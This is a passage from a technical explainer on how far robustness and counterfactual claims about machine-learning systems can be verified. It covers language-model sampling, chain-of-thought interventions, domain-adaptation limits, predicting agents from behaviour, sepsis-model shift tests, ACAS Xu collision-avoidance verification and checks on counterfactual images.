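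Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, rejects the search for hidden noise. If a model's randomness is genuine, its output on one prompt is no evidence about its output on another, and we can find out what it might have said by running it on the other prompt. In the alarm example, this gives 0.6. Beckers argues that the Gumbel method answers a narrower question, about what the output might have been if it had also been close to the original. This restriction can be useful for comparing models, as in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025), which runs several models on the same noise, but it is a drawback when looking for small changes to a prompt that would have changed the answer. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which rewrites students' work, has a setting for how strongly the old noise influences the new text.

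Beckers's view suits most robustness claims about language models, since users of commercial models can rerun a prompt but can't see the sampler. A fresh draw at another prompt doesn't depend on a hidden fact. The view doesn't apply to the cancer patient, because her outcome was evidence about a tumour that already existed.

### Eight samples and three criteria

Fresh runs leave open how many of them must succeed. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They took 600 mathematics problems that every model had solved, interrupted the reasoning at one of five points, and altered it in one of seven ways, such as adding a false step or a paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then continued from the altered text eight times. If K of the eight answers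 were correct, the model was

- *at-least-once-robust* if K was at least 1,
- *majority-robust* if K was at least 5,
- *all-robust* if K was 8.

The models generally recovered by all three criteria, and majority robustness was close to perfect in most cases. Recovery was weakest when another model had paraphrased the reasoning so far, which removed expressions of doubt such as "wait". Recovery also varied with model size. In one comparison, where the reasoning was altered 30% of the way through, majority robustness was 65.3% for the smallest model and 99.3% for QwQ-32B, one of the largest.

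The three criteria can give very different scores to the same model. If each answer is independently correct with the probability on the left, the chances of passing are:

| Chance that one answer is correct | At least once | Majority | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 1% | Below 0.001% |
| 60% | 99.9% | 59% | 1.7% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 99.5% | 43% |
| 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 92% |

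Passing "at least once" shows that the model *might* have answered correctly, in Lewis's sense. This is a sensible standard if a program can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. Passing a majority of the time is evidence that the model would *probably* have been right, and is the relevant standard if the system chooses its answer by majority vote. Passing "all" comes closest to "would have been right", but a model that fails one time in ten still gets all eight right 43% of the time. The average of K/8 estimates the chance that a user who asks once gets a correct answer, which none of these three standards measures.

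All three criteria also depend on the number of samples. A model that succeeds on each sample with 99% probability passes the "all" criterion 92% of the time with eight samples, but only 37% of the time with a hundred. The "at least once" criterion gets easier to pass as the number grows. A model that succeeds with 60% probability passes the majority criterion 59% of the time with eight samples and about 97% of the time with a hundred, because a larger sample shows more reliably whether the probability is above one half. A score on any of the three therefore means little unless the claim states the number of samples.

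Von Recum and colleagues chose problems that the models had already solved so that any errors would come from the alterations. For a system that samples its answers, one success is not enough to ensure this. A model that solves a problem 80% of the time may well have solved it during selection, and could then fail on a later run even with its reasoning unaltered. To attribute the failures to the alterations, a tester would need to compare them with the results of eight continuations of the unaltered reasoning.

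## What evidence can settle a claim

An engineer who can rerun a system under the stated change, such as a language model on an altered prompt, can simply count how often it succeeds. Most claims about a clinic don't allow this. Nobody can dim the lights in last year's examination room or give last night's patient a different sensor, so the evidence has to come from records, from experiments on other patients, or from other hospitals. Whether that evidence can settle a claim depends on three questions:

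- **Is the claim meaningful?** "Had the reading been 3, the alarm would have been right" has no definite truth value until someone says whether the patient would have been sicker.
- **Is its truth identified?** A quantity is *identified* if the available data and the stated assumptions fix it to a single value. If two models of the hospital fit all the data and disagree about the claim, the data can't settle it.
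- **Can a finite sample show it?** Suppose one patient in 10,000 has a reading of 9. Unlimited records would reveal how often the alarm is right about such patients, but a log of 1,000 patients has a 90% chance of containing none of them.

More records of the same kind can make up for a small sample, but they can't make a vague claim precise or determine a quantity that even infinitely many such records would leave uncertain.

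### Records, experiments and the causal hierarchy theorem

The alarm had three different accuracies at a reading of 3, depending on whether we observed the readings, set them, or asked about one patient whose actual result we knew. These three kinds of question form the levels of a hierarchy. The *causal hierarchy theorem* states that for almost every structural causal model, there is another model in which every question at one level has the same answer but some question at the next level up has a different one. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero chance of being an exception.

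For example, in the original model of the alarm, severity causes the reading and the offset is always 1. In a rival model, the reading comes first, and a high number frightens patients into becoming more ill, so T = R − 1. If 80% of the readings are 2 and 20% are 3, the two models produce identical logs. But if someone set every reading to 3, the alarm would be right for 20% of patients in the original model and 100% in the rival one.

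The hospital could tell these models apart by setting the screen to 3 for randomly chosen patients and then measuring their severity. But experiments can also fail to settle a claim about what would have happened for one patient at a different reading. When the alarm behaved randomly, even exact probabilities at both readings left the answer for one patient anywhere between 0.5 and 0.75.

The theorem rules out a general method for answering every interventional question from observational data alone, or every counterfactual question from experiments alone. Some of these questions may still be answerable. The theorem also applies only to data without further assumptions. If we assume that the screen doesn't affect the patient's illness, the logs are enough to give the answer of 20%. Even when data don't determine a quantity, they may still put limits on it.

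### Labels from one hospital, inputs from another

A developer often has labelled cases from an old hospital and unlabelled inputs from a new one. Learning a good classifier for the new hospital from this material is called *domain adaptation*. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied three assumptions that researchers use to justify it:

- The inputs at the two hospitals have similar distributions.
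- Some classifier in a known, simple class has a low error at both hospitals.
- The shift is a covariate shift, so each input has the same label probabilities at both.

Similar inputs and a shared good classifier do give a guarantee when they hold together. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives the standard bound for any classifier h in the class:

error_new(h) ≤ error_old(h) + g + λ.

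Here g measures how differently the two hospitals' inputs are distributed over the regions where classifiers in the class can disagree. λ is the smallest total error that any one classifier in the class makes across the two hospitals. Covariate shift doesn't appear in the bound.

The impossibility results show that, without labels from the new hospital, no algorithm can guarantee success from covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions, either similar inputs or a shared good classifier.

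In one of Ben-David and colleagues' examples, twelve equally spaced points lie on a line, numbered from 0 to 11. The old hospital's inputs are the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the new hospital's are the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. Each point has only one label, so this is a covariate shift. With more points and smaller steps, the two distributions can be as similar as we like by the measure used in the bound. The classifiers in this example answer 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. For each hospital, some classifier of this kind makes no errors, but any that makes none at the old hospital gets at least five of the six new inputs wrong.

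The theorem is about learning, but the example also limits what we can infer about a finished model. Suppose the model always answers 0, and a second version of the new hospital has the same inputs but every label is 0. The developer's data are identical in both versions, yet the claim that the model would have kept its perfect record on the new inputs is false in the first and true in the second.

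Such a pair of hospitals is contrived, and Ben-David and colleagues say that domain adaptation clearly works in practice. They rule out only a guarantee that rests on these assumptions alone. They also warn about a common remedy, giving more weight to the old cases that resemble the new inputs. They describe pairs of tasks with indistinguishable training data in which this reweighting greatly helps performance on one task and severely harms it on the other.

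### How much data is enough

In the example with twelve points, the new inputs never occurred at the old hospital. If they had occurred there, even rarely, then under covariate shift an unlimited supply of old records would reveal their labels and so identify the model's accuracy at the new hospital. The remaining difficulty would be collecting enough records.

Ben-David measures this with a ratio C. If every input is at least C times as common at the old hospital as at the new one, then under covariate shift

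error_new(h) ≤ error_old(h) / C.

If C is 0.5, a model with an error of 1% at the old hospital has an error of at most 2% at the new one. If C is 0.01, the bound is 100%, which rules nothing out.

Even a favourable ratio doesn't make learning cheap. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. In one version of the result, C is at least one half, the labelling rule is the same at both hospitals, and the learner knows a very simple class that contains a perfect classifier for the new one. To keep the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner may still need at least

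√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) |X|)

examples from the two hospitals combined, where |X| is the number of possible inputs. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, with ε and δ both 0.1, that is about 10¹¹⁸ examples.

This is a worst case over all the problems that fit the assumptions, including ones in which neighbouring images have unrelated labels. Ben-David shows that a simple method, copying the label of the nearest old case, needs far less data if the boundaries between labels mostly run through regions where few inputs fall. This further assumption is plausible for many tasks, but unlabelled inputs don't show whether it is true.

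### Two internal models of one medical AI

The evidence about an AI agent is often a record of what it chose and what happened next. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much can be inferred from such a record about the agent's choices in a new environment. They assume that the agent has a *world model*, represented as a structural causal model, and that it picks the decision with the highest expected payoff according to that model. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its world model gives the correct probabilities for the results of every decision in the training environment.

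In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Whether a treatment works depends on the patient's blood pressure, coded as 0 or 1, and on unobserved characteristics that divide patients into five equally common types. The hospital wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table gives two possible world models. Each pair of entries shows whether A works and whether B works.

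| Type of patient | Blood pressure in training | Training results, both models | Pressure fixed at 1, first model | Pressure fixed at 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No, yes | No, yes | No, yes |
| 2 | 0 | No, yes | No, no | Yes, no |
| 3 | 0 | Yes, no | No, yes | Yes, no |
| 4 | 1 | Yes, yes | Yes, yes | Yes, yes |
| 5 | 0 | No, no | No, yes | Yes, no |
| **Success rate** | | **40%, 60%** | **20%, 80%** | **80%, 40%** |

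The two models agree about everything that happens in training, but with blood pressure fixed at 1, an agent with the first model would choose B and an agent with the second would choose A. Someone who had watched the system for years and knew the exact success rate of each treatment at each blood pressure still couldn't say which treatment the system would choose.

Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* under a shift if observers can rule out at least one decision, because some alternative is better in every world model that fits the evidence. An agent is *strongly predictable* if they can rule out every decision except one. The two are equivalent when the agent chooses between only two treatments. If there are ten, weak predictability might still be useful if the treatment ruled out is the dangerous one.

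Their first theorem says exactly when an agent is weakly predictable under an intervention that fixes some variables Z at values z. In the simplest case, where the outcome Y is 0 or 1 and the agent knows nothing else about the patient, observers can rule out a decision d* if and only if there is another decision d such that

P_d(Y = 1, Z = z) > P_d*(Y = 1, Z = z) + 1 − P_d*(Z = z).

The subscripts show which decision the agent made. The left side is the success that d is certain to have, because it comes from cases where Z was already z and the intervention changes nothing. The right side is the greatest success that d* could have, assuming d* works in every case the intervention changes.

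In the example, blood pressure was already 1 for 40% of patients. Treatment A worked for half of them, or 20% of all patients, and B worked for all of them. The agent's behaviour doesn't constrain what it expects for the other 60%. If A works for all of those patients and B for none, the success rates are 80% for A and 40% for B, so B's advantage over A is −0.4. If B works for all of them and A for none, the rates are 20% for A and 100% for B, so A's advantage over B is −0.8. Bellot and colleagues report these values as the lower bounds. Because both are negative, the agent could choose either treatment.

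The formula also shows that observers could have ruled out A if the treatments had the same success rates among patients with a blood pressure of 1, but more than two thirds of the training patients had been in that group.

Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the agent's probabilities can differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the bounds fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the agent pursues its own idea of health instead of the recorded outcome, but counts at least 90% of the recorded successes as successes, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If the agent knows that the mechanism behind blood pressure will change but nobody knows how, the bound is −1 whatever the data, so observed behaviour cannot rule out any decision. Experience in several environments and knowledge of which variables share hidden causes both narrow the range.

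A hospital can sometimes avoid the problem by telling the system about the second drug and seeing what it recommends. The hospital then knows which drug the system would choose, but not whether that choice is right, because the hospital's records also fit both models. Suppose the system has the second model, but the first is true of real patients. The system would choose A, which works for 20% of patients, when B would have worked for 80%, even though its forecasts were perfect throughout training.

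### What an agent must know to adapt to many shifts

To avoid such mistakes under every change of this kind, an agent needs to know more than the frequencies in its training data. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a precise version of this in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. They measure failure by *regret*, which is how far the expected payoff of the agent's policy falls below that of the best possible policy. If the agent has zero regret under a large enough set of shifts, then for almost all decision tasks of the kind they study, its policies under those shifts are enough to determine the causal model of everything that influences the payoff, including causal relations between variables the agent never observes.

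The set of shifts contains all mixtures of *local interventions*. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as setting it to a constant or adding 1 to it. A mixture picks one of several of these interventions at random.

The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the agent changes its mind. We can illustrate this with an ideal alarm that knows how likely each severity is, can't see the reading, and treats both kinds of error as equally bad. It should sound when a severity of 2 is more likely than not. Suppose that we set the severity to 2 with probability p and otherwise leave it alone. If q is the ordinary share of patients with a severity of 2, the alarm should start to sound when

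p + (1 − p)q = 0.5.

If the alarm switches at p = 0.375, then q must be 0.2. We have learned how common severe illness is from the alarm's decisions alone. Richens and Everitt's algorithm uses many such switching points to recover the whole causal model.

Real agents aren't optimal, so a second theorem allows some regret. It recovers an approximate causal model that may omit weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. A third theorem shows the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret across all these shifts.

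The theorems assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine the payoff. This is true of classification but not of a robot whose movements change its surroundings. The theorems also assume that the best policy sometimes depends on the environment, since otherwise an agent could succeed everywhere without knowing anything about it. They hold even when the agent knows which shift has occurred, which strengthens the result because an agent adapting to an unknown shift needs everything it would need for a known one.

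The main limit on using the result as evidence is that it requires robustness to a very large set of shifts. An agent that has succeeded at three hospitals hasn't shown low regret under every mixture of local interventions on every variable, so the theorem doesn't show that it has a full causal model. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to fewer shifts to require less causal knowledge, but still some. "Having learned" a causal model means that someone could work the model out from the agent's policies, not that the agent stores anything like a diagram.

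The causal hierarchy theorem is more useful for testing ambitious claims. Suppose a developer says that a classifier trained only on labelled cases from one hospital will adapt to any change in either its inputs or its labels. Adapting in this way requires information about whether the labels cause the inputs or the inputs cause the labels. The theorem shows that data from a single hospital don't generally reveal this, so the developer has to say where the missing information came from. The source might be unlabelled inputs from other hospitals, an experiment, or an assumption about the disease.

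### Finding the worst case in one dataset

A more modest approach is to specify what could change and use existing test data to estimate how badly a finished model would then do. *Evaluating Model Robustness to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) presents a method that needs only the model's errors on one test set. The user divides the variables into those whose distribution stays fixed (Z), those whose distribution given Z can shift (W), and the rest. For example, if doctors might change which patients they send for a blood test, W is whether the doctor ordered the test, and Z includes the patient's age and disease status.

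The user also chooses a shift size α between 0 and 1. The method then has three steps:

1. Estimate the model's expected error for each combination of W and Z.
2. Among cases with the same Z, select the fraction 1 − α with the highest expected error.
3. Average the error over the selected cases.

No event can become more than 1/(1 − α) times as common among cases with the same Z. For the alarm, let Z be severity and W the offset. Suppose 10% of patients with severity 1 have an offset of 2, which causes a false alarm. If α is 0.5, the worst half of the patients with severity 1 includes all of these false alarms, so the error rate doubles to 20%. If α is 0.9, the worst tenth consists entirely of false alarms.

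With many variables, machine learning models have to estimate both the expected errors and the cut-offs in the second step, which can bias the result. Subbaswamy and colleagues fit these models on one part of the data, apply them to another, and add a correction. They prove that the error in the final estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N test cases if the models improve quickly enough with more data. They also show how to calculate a confidence interval.

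They tried the method on two models that diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data came from 278,947 visits to one hospital's emergency department, with a test set of 10,000 patients. One model was trained in the ordinary way, and the other was trained to stay stable when doctors change how they order tests. At this hospital, 11% of patients had the laboratory test. Experts judged that no plausible policy would test more than 50%, which corresponds to an α of 0.79.

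Subbaswamy and colleagues called a model unsafe if it was less accurate than always giving the more common answer. The stable model stayed above this level for every plausible shift. The ordinary model fell below it when α exceeded 0.65, where at most about 31% of patients would have the test.

This standard of safety is weak. Only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis, so a program that never diagnoses it is 97.9% accurate, which is exactly the threshold. The experiment supports the claim that the stable model's accuracy would have stayed above that level, but a hospital would also need to know how many cases of sepsis the model would have missed.

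Whether a model counts as robust also depends on what is held fixed. When Subbaswamy and colleagues let age, sex and disease status shift along with test orders, both models fell below the threshold after even a small shift, and their worst-case accuracies were almost the same. A report that called the stable model "robust to shifts of size 0.79" would be correct for changes in testing policy but not for changes in the patient population.

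All of these estimates assume that the shifted population contains only kinds of cases that the test set also contains, and that the model's expected error on each kind stays the same. Subbaswamy and colleagues say that data from an emergency department can't show how a model would do in intensive care, where different things happen to patients. Estimates for large shifts also rely on few cases. At an α of 0.79, the estimate comes from about a fifth of the test set, so it is much less precise.

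### Shifts with a stated form

Selecting the worst fraction of cases can produce a policy that no hospital would adopt. Thams and colleagues show this in a simulation where doctors order a test for 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. If the method selects the worst 20% of each group, it can fill the selections entirely with tested healthy patients and untested sick ones. The worst case is then a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. The same happens for any fraction below 27%.

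Their alternative, the *parametric robustness set*, contains only shifts of a stated form and limited size, such as the change δ in log-odds from their testing example. The user supplies the model's loss on each test case, the variables that can shift, their causes, the form of the shift and its size limit. The loss can be any measure of error, and the user doesn't need access to the model.

One way to estimate the loss under a given δ is to reweight the existing cases, but a few cases can then get enormous weights, and searching for the worst δ is hard. Thams and colleagues instead approximate the expected loss near the original distribution by a quadratic:

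loss(δ) ≈ loss(0) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The vector g contains the slopes of the loss, and the matrix H contains its curvature. Both are estimated from the original data. (This g is unrelated to the one in the domain adaptation bound.) For a uniform change in testing, for example, the slope is the average covariance between the loss and the test order among patients with the same causes of testing. Standard software can quickly find the δ within the size limit that maximises the quadratic.

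The alarm example shows where the approximation works. Suppose again that 10% of patients with severity 1 have an offset of 2 and get a false alarm, and that a shift δ changes the log-odds of having that offset.

| Shift δ | Quadratic estimate of error | True error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 23.2% |
| 2 | 42.4% | 45.1% |
| 4 | 103.6% | 85.8% |

The estimate is close for small shifts and impossible for the largest one.

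Thams and colleagues compared this method with a search based on reweighting, using 100 simulated samples of faces and a gender classifier. Because they generated the images, they could create the shifted data and measure the classifier's real accuracy. Their method found the more harmful shift in 96% of cases and took 0.01 seconds on average, compared with 2.14 seconds for the reweighting search. It predicted an average accuracy of 86.3% under the shifts it found, and the true figure was 87.4%. The reweighting search predicted 82.1% for its own shifts, but the true figure was 88.9%. It tended to choose shifts that looked harmful only because the estimate was noisy.

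A search for the worst shift can also explain a classifier's weakness. In one typical case, the worst shift raised the proportion of older women who were bald from 4.7% to 10.9% and reduced the proportion of young women wearing lipstick from 92.4% to 86.8%. This suggests the classifier relied on those features. None of 400 random shifts of the same size reduced its accuracy as much.

This is an estimate, whereas Wang and colleagues' bound for a known causal network is a guarantee. Its accuracy depends on the data, on the shift being small enough for the quadratic approximation to hold, and above all on the user having listed the right changes. Thams and colleagues warn that the worst-case loss may be misleadingly low if the stated shifts leave out important real ones.

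### Test sets from new settings

The most direct evidence is often a labelled test set from another setting, such as a new hospital. Nobody has to assume which mechanisms stay the same, because the new hospital's data already reflect whatever combination of changes occurs there. The impossibility results for domain adaptation also don't apply, since they cover cases where labels from the new setting are unavailable.

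Subbaswamy and colleagues used such a test set to check their method. A second hospital had patients similar to the first's: 2.8% had sepsis compared with 2.1%, and 39% were women compared with 42%. But it tested 23% of patients instead of 11%, which corresponds to an α of 0.53. The ordinary model's accuracy there was close to the worst case the researchers had estimated for that α from the first hospital's data. This is encouraging, but a worst-case estimate is only meant to be a lower limit on accuracy, so the close match may be partly luck. Results from one hospital also can't show that the limit would hold at others with the same testing rate.

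A good result at a new hospital shows that the model worked under one shift. Even if two hospitals had exactly the same readings, the alarm could be right about every patient at the first and only 70% at the second, if high readings came from sicker patients at the first and from a larger offset at the second. Subbaswamy and colleagues argue more generally that external test sets are only weak evidence that a model will work elsewhere if nobody can say how they differ from the original data, or if they don't differ much from one another. Collecting more varied data may be too expensive, and sometimes it would be unethical.

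Evidence about new hospitals accumulates more slowly than evidence about new patients. If a model makes no mistakes on 100 randomly chosen patients at a new hospital, we can be 95% confident that its error rate at that hospital is below 3%. If it passes at ten hospitals chosen at random from all the hospitals that matter, we can be 95% confident that it would fail at no more than 26% of them. But developers usually test at hospitals that agree to share their data, which may also be the ones with the best equipment.

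Another clinic may also differ from the first in ways the claim doesn't mention. To support the claim "had our photographs been darker, the model would still have graded 90% of them correctly", a clinic might use results from a second clinic with poor lighting. If the second clinic's patients are younger, the model may do well there because their eyes are easier to grade. Comparing patients between sites, as Subbaswamy and colleagues did, can reveal such differences only in recorded variables.

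Failures are easier to interpret than successes when the claim covers a whole range of shifts. If accuracy is definitely below the required level at even one hospital within the stated range, the claim is false, and showing this doesn't require a causal model. Good results at any number of hospitals can't prove the claim without an assumption about the untested shifts. A developer can use the worst-case search to decide where to test next, by looking for a hospital whose practices resemble the most harmful shift.

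## Where such claims are well defined in practice

A system that works well at several hospitals may not work well at the next one. A few systems avoid this problem because they receive only a handful of numbers, each within a known range, so a computer can check every combination. Networks that advise aircraft how to avoid each other are the standard example. Robustness claims are harder to define precisely for systems that receive photographs, harder still for self-driving cars, because other drivers react to what the car does, and hardest for language models.

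### Collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft, the "intruder", comes near, the system advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. Its designers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (2017) describes a replacement made of 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. The system chooses a network based on its own previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. The chosen network receives five numbers: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, the direction it is flying, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores the five possible pieces of advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

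The paper introduced an algorithm, also called Reluplex, and used it to check ten properties of these networks. Property 3 covers cases where an intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within about 3 degrees of straight ahead, and flying almost directly at the aircraft. The aircraft's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's is at least 960. The property requires that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score in any of these cases. The algorithm proved this for all 42 networks it checked.

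Such a property specifies almost every part of a robustness claim. Suppose the intruder was 1,700 feet ahead and the network advised a turn. It is true that the network would still have advised a turn if the intruder had been 1,550 feet ahead and the other four inputs had been the same, and nobody needs to explain why the distance would have been different. The claim about the bedside alarm needed that explanation because the right response depended on how ill the patient was, which the alarm never received as an input, whereas this property depends only on numbers that the network receives.

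A precisely defined property can still be the wrong one to require. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks. The researchers later decided that this was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. They took the failure of property 8 more seriously because it exposed an input where a network disagreed with the original table, and they planned to retrain that network.

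The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. These networks are now a routine test for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition in which each tool had 116 seconds for each of 186 questions about these networks.

Even here, the verdict can depend on rounding. Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so its proofs were not absolutely guaranteed. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct. For example, with the severity at 1, the alarm is right at every reading up to a limit of 2.49995, but a tolerance of 0.0001 allows a reading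 of 2.50005, where it is wrong.

The 2026 rules require the input to stay exactly within the original limits, and the organisers run the network themselves in a fixed software environment. The rules still allow a tolerance of 0.0001 on the outputs, but a counterexample that needs it no longer counts against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results very close to a boundary may still depend on how a particular program rounds. Ordinary software errors are also a concern, since eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample.

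### From the network to the aircraft

Under Property 3, the network will advise a turn, but the turn may not help. At the lowest speeds the property allows, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second, so from 1,800 feet they meet in less than a second. A strong turn changes the heading by 3 degrees per second, which would move the aircraft sideways by only about 22 feet in that time. If both aircraft are at the same height, passing within 500 feet of each other counts as a near mid-air collision. The property can therefore hold when a near mid-air collision is already unavoidable.

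Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters instead of single decisions. Each alternative input is a starting arrangement of two aircraft, and the specification is that they never have a near mid-air collision. The background conditions favored the system: perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice, constant speeds, and an intruder that flies straight. Bak and Tran worked backwards from near mid-air collisions to find starting arrangements that could lead to them.

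The backward search usually found a failure within a minute. In one case, an intruder was approaching from behind and the aircraft was already moving out of its path, but the system turned the aircraft back into danger. Random testing would probably have missed some of the failures. Simulations of 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters at equal height produced about 17 near collisions per batch, none with the aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

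Bak and Tran proved safety when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for a modified system that rounds its inputs, for example to the nearest 250 feet, before running the networks. The original networks have no such proof, and they led to a near collision at 964 feet per second.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, showed how to prove safety for flights of any length. Earlier researchers had proved a set of manoeuvres safe for unlimited time, so they checked whether a network's advice always belonged to that set. If it does, the same guarantee applies to the network. Verifiers can handle this check because it concerns single outputs rather than an endless flight.

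Teuber and colleagues applied this to related networks that advise climbing or descending. With an intruder in level flight, the networks were safe when the previous advice was "do not climb" or "do not descend", and unsafe after each of the other six advisories they checked. In one failure, the aircraft had been told to climb and the network then told it to descend, causing a near collision six seconds later. The proofs leave out situations where the network advises "clear of conflict". When the intruder could climb or descend, they found failures even in the two cases that had been safe.

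These networks still differ from the final product. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) explains that some of the real systems were still in development and not public, so the researchers built open-source imitations based on early versions. A proof about an imitation shows that the method works, but it establishes little about the aircraft's final software.

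### Photographs and learned shifts

No short list of limits on pixels describes "the same street in fog". Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, let a *generative model*, a network that produces images, define the alternatives. The model learns from pairs of images taken with and without the shift. It then receives an image x and a short list of numbers z that controls how the shift appears. The region around x is

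S(x) = {G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ},

where G is the generative model, μ(x) is the typical setting for that image, σ(x) is the usual spread around it, and δ limits how far z can go. The specification is that the classifier gives every image in S(x) the original label of x.

To check this, Wu and colleagues join the generative model to the classifier to form one larger network whose input is z. The verifier replaces the network's curved functions with straight-line bounds. If it finds a counterexample that exists only because the bounds are loose, it tightens the bounds around that point and tries again.

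For each shift, the researchers took 100 correctly classified images and counted how many they could certify, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. The first three rows are for handwritten digits, and the last is for small colour photographs.

| Shift | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Shear (slanting the digit) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
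| Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

A zero here may only mean that the verifier ran out of time, so it doesn't show that the classifier failed on all 100 digits. A high number is more informative because each certified image comes with a proof.

Certification can also distinguish between classifiers with similar test accuracy. Two networks were 78.7% and 79.5% accurate on digits slanted by the generative model. At δ = 0.1, the verifier certified 37.0% of a sample of digits for one and 73.8% for the other. A third network, whose training took the shift into account, reached 96.5% accuracy and 86.6% certification.

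These results are difficult to translate into a claim about real fog. The limit δ doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of fog, because its effect depends on the image and the generative model. Generated images also differ from real ones. According to the theory behind the method, a good generative model can, under favourable conditions, come close to most real shifted images, but a classifier could be right about every generated image and wrong about a real one that differs slightly from all of them.

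Carrying over the original label is reasonable when fog is added to a picture of a ship, but not always when a picture of a retina is darkened. If some of the dark photographs in the training pairs were dark because the eye was bleeding, the generative model would learn to add bleeding to some pictures, and the original grade would be wrong for those. Whoever collects the pairs has to decide before training whether both photographs in a pair must show the eye in the same condition.

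Wu and colleagues recommend inspecting both the generated shifts and the counterexamples. Because a counterexample is an image, a person can look at it and may find that the generative model, rather than the classifier, is at fault. Collecting the pairs of images may take a lot of work, because someone has to photograph the same street at different times of day.

Physics can sometimes replace the learned model. One test in the 2026 competition uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of indoor scenes to check whether a classifier would still recognise an object if the camera moved. A camera movement is a much clearer antecedent than δ, but the movements tested are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The verifier also receives only each pixel's highest and lowest values during the movement, so the region it checks includes combinations of pixel values that no camera position would produce.

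### Checking a counterfactual image

If a program claims to show how *this* eye would have looked in a dim room, we need some way to check the picture without a real photograph to compare it with. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) builds on three properties that counterfactuals have in every causal model. Let F(x, a, b) be the image a program produces when it changes some factor of image x, such as the lighting, from a to b. In the form that researchers now test them, the properties are:

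- **Composition:** Changing nothing leaves the image as it was, so F(x, a, a) = x.
- **Effectiveness:** The change takes effect, so the lighting in F(x, a, b) really is b.
- **Reversibility:** Changing the lighting and then changing it back returns the original image, so F(F(x, a, b), b, a) = x.

*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) measures composition and reversibility by how much the returned pixels differ from the originals. For effectiveness, it uses another model to predict the changed factor from the new image and compares the prediction with the intended value. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) calls effectiveness the hardest property to measure fairly, because only an oracle could know for certain whether the change succeeded. For example, if the predictor predicts lighting from the edges of the picture, a program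 could pass by darkening only the edges.

The scores can also mislead when read separately. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) notes that a program that always returns the original image has an error of 0 for both composition and reversibility, and only the effectiveness score shows that it is useless. The paper also describes trade-offs between effectiveness and the other two, so a comparison is inconclusive unless one program scores better on all three.

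A program can pass all three tests and still produce the wrong picture. For example, it might turn a bright photograph of Anna's eye into a dark one of Ben's, and a bright photograph of Ben's into a dark one of Anna's, then swap the eyes back when it brightens the pictures again. Changing nothing returns the same photograph, the dark pictures are dark, and reversing the change restores the original. But if Anna's and Ben's correct grades differ, testing the grading model on Ben's eye instead of Anna's could give the wrong verdict about Anna.

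The October 2025 paper proposes a stricter composition test, in which different sequences of changes that end at the same setting should produce the same image. This would catch a program that swaps the eyes at every change of light, because going from bright to dim to dark would swap them twice and going directly from bright to dark would swap them once. The test wouldn't catch a program that always shows the other person's eye in dim and dark conditions. The three properties hold in every causal model, so testing them can show that a program fits no causal model, but not which model is true of eyes.

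### Driving without the takeover

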